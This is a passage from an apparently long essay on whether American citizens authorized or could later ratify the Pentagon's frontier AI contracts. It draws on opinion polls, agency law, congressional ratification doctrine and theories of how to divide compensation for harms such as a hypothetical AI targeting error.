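| Change Research, March 8–12 | 47% | 31% | 78% | 14% |

Change Research writes that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", but in its own poll 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. After the first of these polls and before the other two, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Republican support for the company was much lower in the later polls. The table can't measure how much support changed, because the polls asked different questions and Change Research's named Hegseth. Still, the pattern resembles Christenson and Kriner's finding that people mostly judge executive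 actions by party.

Campaign groups commissioned polls too. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,251 likely voters thought the government shouldn't be able to compel companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% thought the same about access for analyzing Americans' personal data. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents to a Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. These groups have a stake in the answers, but the results are close to those of Morning Consult's poll for the foundation, in which 79% wanted a human to make the final decision.

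These polls are more useful to a critic than the ones on speed because they concern the "any lawful use" clause. In all three polls in the table, more people wanted companies to be able to set limits than wanted the military to have full use. But 56% of respondents in the February poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 30% had no view on labeling suppliers a supply chain risk. Many respondents were forming an opinion during the poll from a pollster's short summary.

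Some people also misunderstood the deal. One man told Change Research that Anthropic had taken $200 million of public money and so couldn't tell the government how to use the technology. He had mistaken the award's maximum value for a payment.

### Polls about the deals themselves

One poll, which the Rainey Center, a policy research organization, conducted with 1,008 registered voters in late February, did cover government AI contracts. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that voters are deeply skeptical of multibillion-dollar contracts with big technology companies to deploy AI in areas like law enforcement and immigration. For every government use in the survey, more people disapproved than approved. Harbath (2026), in *America's AI Reality Doesn't Add Up*, discloses a seat on the center's advisory board.

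This is the poll result that comes closest to measuring public opinion on government purchases of AI, and it supports the critic. But "multibillion-dollar" poorly describes the Pentagon's frontier AI awards, which were capped at $200 million each, or the offer of Claude for a dollar. Law enforcement and immigration are also among the most contested things a government does. Someone who dislikes AI helping to choose whom to deport may not object to AI that summarizes maintenance records.

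EMI (2026) asked a milder question, whether people support AI firms working with the government on technology for national security or defense. Only 32% of those who answered were against, while 31% were in favor and 37% were neither. EMI, which supplies survey samples, also tested how much the source of respondents matters. Support ranged from 22% in one online panel to 42% in another. EMI has a commercial interest in showing that clients need a blend of panels, but a 20-point range is still a good reason not to rely heavily on any single online poll about AI and defense.

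The public clearly thinks AI is developing too fast, probably dislikes giving the military unlimited use of it, and has no settled view on whether the government should buy it.

### What opposition could prove

If the polls had found clear opposition to the contracts, a critic could argue that officials lacked actual authority. Actual authority requires officials, as citizens' agents, to reasonably believe that they are doing what citizens want. They couldn't reasonably believe this if they knew that most citizens didn't want frontier AI bought in a hurry.

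The critic has one very good piece of evidence for this, a Fox News poll published on December 18, 2025. It found that about 80% of voters preferred careful development to a rapid race with countries like China. About three weeks later, Hegseth's memo put speed first. Voters and Hegseth had weighed nearly the same two dangers and reached opposite conclusions. He may never have seen the poll, but it was not obscure.

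The argument's weakness is that an agent's belief has to rest on something the principal has communicated to the agent. A client who complains to her neighbor about risky shares hasn't instructed her broker to sell them. Likewise, people who answer a pollster don't think they are giving the Defense Department an order, and might answer differently if they were. Unlike opinion polls, elections and letters to Congress are ways of instructing officials.

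But if the neighbor phones the broker and repeats what the client said, a decent broker will call her before buying more. Polls can create a similar duty. They can't withdraw officials' authority, but they make it harder for officials to presume that the public would accept a decision, and so give them a reason to ask. Officials could have taken comments on the frontier AI awards or invited Congress to vote on the "any lawful use" rule. A duty to ask seems to be the most that majority opposition could establish, and it applies better to the contracts' terms than to the decision to buy.

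### Why officials may disagree with the public

A defender of the contracts will say that citizens elect representatives to use their judgment, even when the public disagrees. Officials see classified reports and can spend months on a question that a poll respondent answers in seconds. Lax and Phillips's findings also suggest that if majority opposition canceled authorization, many policies besides AI contracts would lack it. In YouGov's July poll, 55% opposed raising the Defense Department's budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion and 30% favored it, but few people would conclude that soldiers' pay raises lack citizens' authorization.

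The critic can answer that this defense depends on trust, and the public doesn't trust these officials with AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. In *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, 55% of voters had little or no trust in the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. In the Fox News poll, only 11% wanted the president to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults expect government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use.

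These numbers are bad for an administration that claims to speak for the American people against technology executives, but hardly anyone else does better. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, an independent review board came first with 22%, and the military and the AI companies got 14% each. If officials needed the public's trust to act on AI, nobody would have the authority to slow it down either.

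People also want things that conflict. The AI Policy Institute's respondents put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate, by 71% to 17%. Morning Consult found that 71% wanted the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even if it chose not to deploy them. An official who buys frontier models for the military can truthfully say that most Americans want the military to keep its advantage. People elect officials to decide which of these wishes should take priority.

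A government can also buy AI while slowing its development. Congress could ban training more powerful models and let the Pentagon keep using the ones it has. Buying AI can help make development more cautious, since a large customer can insist on safety tests. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 59% supported letting government experts test the most advanced models before release, which requires some kind of agreement between the government and the companies that build them.

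That reply is strong for a cautious buyer but weaker for a department whose strategy treats buying AI quickly as a goal and calls for contracts free of company limits. Officials who present their purchases as part of a race can't easily claim that those purchases have nothing to do with speed.

### A poll that would bear on authorization

To bear directly on authorization, a pollster would have to describe a real deal and then separate two things that polls usually run together, whether people like a decision and whether they think it was the officials' to make. For example:

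1. In 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay OpenAI up to $200 million to develop military and office uses of its AI, and committed about $2 million at the start. Should it have done this with no limits beyond existing law, done it with extra limits on surveillance and weapons, or not done it?
2. Whatever you think of the agreement, was it the department's decision to make, or should Congress have voted on it first?

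People who opposed the agreement but said it was the department's decision would be like voters whose candidate lost, accepting the officials' authority but disliking how they used it. People who liked the agreement but thought Congress should have voted on it would be a problem for the defender, because their approval wouldn't amount to accepting that authority. If most people said the decision wasn't the department's to make, that would be evidence that officials had gone beyond what the public trusted them to do, though Stilz could still ignore it.

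The pollster should also let people say they have never heard of the agreement. Many probably haven't, so a deliberative poll would suit the subject better than a quick survey. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefing material, question experts and argue with each other before they answer. Their answers show what the public might think if it had the time, which is useful to an official who sincerely wants to know what citizens would accept. They wouldn't show that anyone else had agreed to anything, because participants can't consent on other people's behalf.

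## Later approval, and responsibility without authorization

Even if citizens hadn't authorized an AI contract when officials signed it, they could still authorize it afterward, which lawyers call ratification. For example, if a broker buys shares without a client's permission and the client decides to keep them once the price rises, the purchase counts as if the client had ordered it. If nobody ratifies a contract and it harms someone, a citizen may still share responsibility for repairing the harm, but for reasons other than authorization.

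### What the principal has to know

The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes the standard definition of ratification, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had actual authority. Approval binds a principal only if the principal knew the material facts. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a model jury instruction, quotes a ruling that this applies to both implied and express approval. People therefore don't ratify a deal by staying silent about it if they have never heard of it.

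Ratification must also be specific. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal can consent in advance to everything an agent will do, whereas approval after the fact has to identify the conduct it covers. A broad mandate might be enough to authorize AI purchases beforehand, but if it doesn't cover some contract, an equally broad approval later can't ratify that contract.

In one of DeMott's cases, a man was hurt in a car accident. His lawyer settled with the other driver's insurer for $25,000 without his permission, then ran off with the money. The man got $25,000 from a state fund for clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by keeping it he had ratified the settlement. A Colorado court refused to conclude that without more facts.

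Keeping a benefit can be a sign of consent, as DeMott accepts, but only if the person can refuse it. If an AI system makes the country a little safer, our citizen can't give back her share of the safety, so we can't infer from her keeping it whether she approves.

Ignorance isn't always a defense, though. In the case the American Law Institute reports, a marketing firm sent an illegal text-message advertisement. A federal appeals court found that the firm's principal hadn't ratified the message, because the principal didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. By implication, a principal who ignores obvious warning signs is in a weaker position. After a year of lawsuits and boycotts, Americans arguably know enough to have reason to look into the AI contracts, although looking won't help much where the terms are classified.

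Four other companies in the case couldn't have ratified the message, because the firm wasn't their agent and hadn't claimed to be. The same rule limits what citizens could ratify. OpenAI trains its next model on its own behalf, so citizens wouldn't make that research their own act by approving the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, however strongly they approved.

### Who could approve a contract afterward

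The Pentagon extended its OpenAI agreement by a year, to June 2027. This shows that officials still want the deal, but an agent doesn't gain the principal's approval by repeating an act. A renewal can count as ratification only if someone above the agency in the chain knowingly approves it.

Voters could in principle approve a contract after it is signed, but they would need to know its terms and have an election that was largely about them. Andrew Jackson's reelection after he vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States' charter is about as close as American elections have come to this. The next presidential election isn't until November 2028.

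Congress is a better candidate, since it can demand documents and vote on a single subject. American law also lets Congress ratify an agency's action by paying for it. GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a guide from Congress's audit office, gives three conditions that generally have to hold:

1. The agency had at least an arguable legal basis for what it did.
2. Congress had specific knowledge of the facts.
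3. The appropriation clearly grants the authority that the agency claims.

The old Post Office Department met this standard when it tried a new way of transporting mail. Congress funded the department with full knowledge of the experiment, and a court held that this ratified the experiment. The District of Columbia did not meet the standard. It argued that Congress had ratified some improper funding practices because its budget documents included information about them, but GAO found that the documents were unclear, didn't make Congress as a whole aware of the practices, and weren't reflected in the wording of any law. An AI agreement that appears only in a long budget justification would probably fail for the same reasons.

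The Supreme Court took a similarly strict view in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). Congress had kept funding a dam in Tennessee after officials declared a small fish in the river, the snail darter, an endangered species. The appropriations committees indicated in their reports that they wanted the dam finished anyway. The Court held that lump-sum appropriations and committee reports couldn't override the Endangered Species Act. The fish's defenders lost only when Congress passed a law in 1979 exempting the dam.

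(Courts might someday draw these lines elsewhere. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) points out that GAO and executive-branch lawyers developed most of the principles of federal spending law, and that judges may now take a larger part.)

Classified terms are a problem for the second condition, because briefing a few committee members doesn't inform Congress as a whole. Congress could answer that it doesn't wish to know everything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) has a similar rule for conflicts of interest. An agent must disclose the material facts to get the principal's consent, except those the principal has indicated it doesn't wish to know. If Congress voted to approve the AI agreements "including their classified annexes", it would at least be choosing not to know what the annexes contain. But members who don't wish to know which satellites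 a model works with may still care whether it reads Americans' messages, so the vote would have to specify what kind of facts they were agreeing not to know.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January, so the new Congress could reconsider the deals. Myers (2026), in *A Democratic Congress could derail major Pentagon plans*, expects funding fights and investigations that could put several projects at risk, including a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Sampson (2026), in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*, reports that Adam Smith, who wants to chair the House Armed Services Committee again, has called for greater scrutiny of military operations abroad. This scrutiny could, but need not, extend to the software used in those operations.

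Suppose Congress did one of the following in 2027:

| What Congress does | Does it ratify the existing deals? |
|---|---|
| Passes the usual lump sums without mentioning the deals | No |
| Briefs a few members in secret, after which a committee report praises the deals | No, because neither the briefing nor the report speaks for Congress |
| Obtains the contracts, debates them and funds them by name | Yes |
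| Does the same, but limits how the military may use the models from then on | Yes, and the limits apply to later use |
| Investigates the deals, then does nothing | Unclear |

In the fourth case, Congress would approve the existing deals as they stand and change the rules for future ones. It couldn't approve the parts it liked and reject the rest. DeMott explains that most legal systems forbid a principal to do this, because the other party agreed to the whole bargain.

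The last case is the hardest. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris studied fifteen of the Court's cases and concluded that a principal who knows the material facts can ratify an act by approving it, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. A Congress that learned exactly what "any lawful use" permits and then did nothing for two years would seem to have waited too long. But the president can veto any bill in which Congress objects, so members might stay silent because they had already tried to object and failed. DeMott describes a South African rule that suits this situation, under which silence amounts to ratification only if an intention to ratify is the only reasonable interpretation of it.

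Congress might also keep funding a system it would never have bought. If commanders depend on a model, as they reportedly did on Claude in Iran, cutting it off during a war could endanger soldiers. American agency law has a sensible rule for this situation. If an agent lends out a client's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the client can claim what is left of the money and still hold the agent responsible for the loan. Congress could likewise fund a system for another year and still hold officials to account for buying it.

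Even the clearest vote by Congress would have limits. GAO notes that Congress can ratify only what it could have authorized, and that courts haven't used ratification to excuse violations of law. Funding the Pentagon wouldn't legalize the boycott of Anthropic, which Judge Lin thought no statute allowed. And if voters never gave Congress a mandate over frontier AI, Congress can't create one by voting late. But a public vote would give voters something definite to judge at the next election.

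### A reward for secrecy?

Rules that make authorization depend on what citizens know seem to reward governments for secrecy. Suppose two countries buy the same faulty targeting system, and it kills the same number of people in each country's wars. One country publishes the contract and invites objections, while the other tells nobody. If secrecy cancels authorization, citizens of the open country may owe the victims compensation while citizens of the secretive one owe nothing.

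Stilz fears that if citizens could disown what their states do, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines" that cause grave harm for which nobody is liable. Citizens would also have less reason to keep their governments in check. Parrish also worries that victims would go uncompensated. Stilz's and Parrish's theories mostly avoid the problem because they don't require citizens to know about a contract, but it is serious for theories that require consent or publicity.

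The incentive is probably weaker for officials than it sounds, because they keep contracts quiet to avoid criticism or protect secrets, and few do it to spare citizens a moral obligation. The incentive for citizens is more worrying. If they have obligations only for the contracts they know about, they have a reason not to learn about others.

Steinhoff thinks this way of arguing is one-sided. A theory that holds people liable too readily could turn states into "scapegoating machines", which make people pay for things they aren't responsible for. He also points out that victims need compensation, but not necessarily from the citizens of the state that harmed them. Stilz told him she had mentioned the victims only as a reason to look for good grounds for holding citizens responsible. On that reading, the objection can't show that citizens authorized anything, just as a hit-and-run victim's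 need for hospital money can't show that the nearest pedestrian was the driver. The objection does show that authorization can't be the only reason anyone ever has to pay.

### Paying because one can

Huseby treats the worry about victims as a separate ground of liability. He starts from a principle Simon Caney developed for climate change, that if the people responsible for a harm can't or won't pay, those who can pay should. Otherwise the cost falls on people who can't afford it or stays with the victims. Leaving it with the victims amounts to making them liable for what someone else did to them.

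On its own, this doesn't single out the citizens of the state that caused the harm. Norwegians, for example, can afford to compensate people the American army has hurt, too. Huseby therefore also considers incentives. If the prospect of paying makes citizens watch their government more closely, they should pay before equally able foreigners do. If they can't afford it, or if making them pay would do little to improve their government's behavior, the duty moves to others who can pay. At every stage, Huseby also compares how well off everyone is, so poor citizens may owe nothing to rich victims.

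He admits this is bad luck for citizens who did nothing wrong and couldn't have prevented the harm. But the victims have usually had worse luck, and he thinks it reasonable to share bad luck according to people's ability to bear it.

Secrecy also weakens the argument from incentives. Our citizen can't monitor a contract she doesn't know exists, so the prospect of having to pay for it can't make her more watchful. Huseby could reply that citizens who expect to pay for secret deals in general will push for fewer secrets. That is plausible when the bills are large, but when each citizen owes less than a dollar, hardly anyone will take the time to read procurement notices. The company that sold the system and the officials who signed the contract would have a far stronger reason to be careful if they expected to pay. For AI contracts, the argument from incentives may therefore support making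 suppliers and officials pay before ordinary taxpayers do.

### Splitting the bill for the bus

In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins starts with the reasons a state owes something, which she calls the sources of its duty. The state may have done wrong, be especially able to help, have benefited from the harm, or have a close tie to the victims. She assigns each source a share of the burden in proportion to its weight, then divides that share among citizens in proportion to how far the source applies to each of them.

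She illustrates this with five teenagers who do odd jobs together. While they are moving a bookcase, Tim chats instead of watching his step, and the bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a child's foot. Dawn is careful throughout. If the group owes the medical bill purely because of wrongdoing, Tim should pay it all. If the group owes it partly because it is able to help, Dawn should help pay that part.

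A state's wrongdoers may be dead, unknown or too poor to pay. Collins then lets the other sources cover the shortfall, provided they are strong enough to justify the payment without counting the wrongdoing.

Her method can be applied to the AI system that mistook a bus for a military vehicle. Suppose that an American company had honestly reported the system's poor test results, that army officials had ignored them, and that the contract was so obscure that citizens hadn't authorized it. Compensation for the families comes to $100 million. The state owes this 50% because of wrongdoing, 30% because it is able to repair the damage and 20% because of benefit. (All these numbers are invented.)

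1. The officials at fault should pay $50 million, but between them they can manage only $10 million.
2. That leaves $90 million for the other two sources. Their weights are 30 and 20, so ability covers 60% of it, or $54 million, and benefit covers 40%, or $36 million.
3. A levy on companies that profited from the contract raises the $36 million.
4. The $54 million comes from general taxes. Spread over 150 million taxpayers, it averages 36 cents each, and richer people pay more.

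Our citizen owes about 36 cents. If the officials had been able to pay their full share, she would have owed about 20 cents. She owes it because she can afford it and her state can help the families, so it makes no difference whether she knew about the contract or voted against everyone who supported it.

The officials who ignored the tests may be to blame for the deaths, but she isn't to blame for them just because she owes the money. If she later refused to pay her share, she could become blameworthy, but only for refusing.

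Nobody gains from the destruction of a bus, and citizens didn't profit from this harm just because the army's AI is useful elsewhere. The clearest gains come from whatever went wrong beforehand. If officials skipped a $5 million safety test, taxpayers kept $5 million that the government should have spent on preventing the deaths. They had no right to keep that money, but giving it up would cover only a small part of the $100 million.

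Collins answers the question about the Norwegians differently from Huseby. She distinguishes helping victims from repairing a damaged relationship with them. Norway could pay the families' bills, but only the United States can admit what its army did and change how it tests its weapons. Her argument is convincing for apologies and reforms, but less so for the 36 cents, since Norwegian money would buy the same medical care.

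The method also leaves a lot to judgment. If ability and benefit together could justify only $60 million, the families would get $70 million in total. Collins says anyone who finds such a result unacceptable should consider whether these sources carry more weight than they first thought. That may be good advice, but it also lets people adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted. Collins accepts that precise weights will rarely be plausible and that people will have to compromise.

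Some readers will think supporters of the contract should pay more than its opponents. Huseby agrees in principle, because people who endorsed a wrong may bear some moral responsibility for it, but he accepts that telling supporters from opponents is often impractical and could set citizens against each other. If the contract is obscure, few citizens will fall into either group, because people can't support or oppose a deal they have never heard of.

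### Can a contract be half authorized?

So far this report has treated a contract as either authorized or not, but the evidence about the AI deals is mixed. Congress gave the Pentagon the power to buy, said much less about the terms and, according to Judge Lin, never allowed the boycott. This mix doesn't by itself show that citizens half authorized the whole thing and so owe half the bill.

Agency law mostly doesn't treat authorization as a matter of degree. A broker who may buy shares but may not borrow money doesn't have half a permission to buy shares with borrowed money. It is better to describe a mixed case by dividing the deal into its parts. Citizens may have authorized the purchase of a model through Congress without authorizing every use that the contract permits. If the model misreads a satellite picture during an approved task, the harm comes from the authorized part. If an analyst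 uses it to search the messages of innocent Americans, the harm comes from a use that citizens may never have approved. When a harm requires both parts, there is no natural way to assign a fraction of it to each, just as there is none for a fire that required both a match and petrol.

Authorization can also be partial because only some people gave it. On a consent theory, someone who wrote to the Pentagon in support of the OpenAI deal, knowing its terms, may have authorized it for herself while her neighbor hasn't. If half the country did the same, that half could be liable and the rest not, which is different from everyone being half liable.

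Parrish holds that opponents of a war owe less than its supporters, though both groups have authorized the state in the same way, by needing it. One can therefore accept that people owe different shares without thinking that authorization comes in degrees.

Collins's scheme offers the most useful sense in which authorization could matter. Her list of sources is open-ended, so someone could add authorization and give it more weight where the public had notice, a debate and a chance to object. Suppose authorization supplied a fifth of the state's reason to compensate the families. The citizens who had authorized the deal would then pay a fifth of the bill, or $20 million, and the other sources would determine who paid the rest. If nobody had authorized the deal, the families could still receive the full $100 million, as long as the other sources were strong enough to justify it.

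Weights like these help divide responsibility after something has gone wrong, but they do little to help an official decide whether to sign a contract. The American Law Institute's rules require an agent to act only within their actual authority. An official who thinks the public has only partly authorized a contract should get clearer approval or sign a narrower one.
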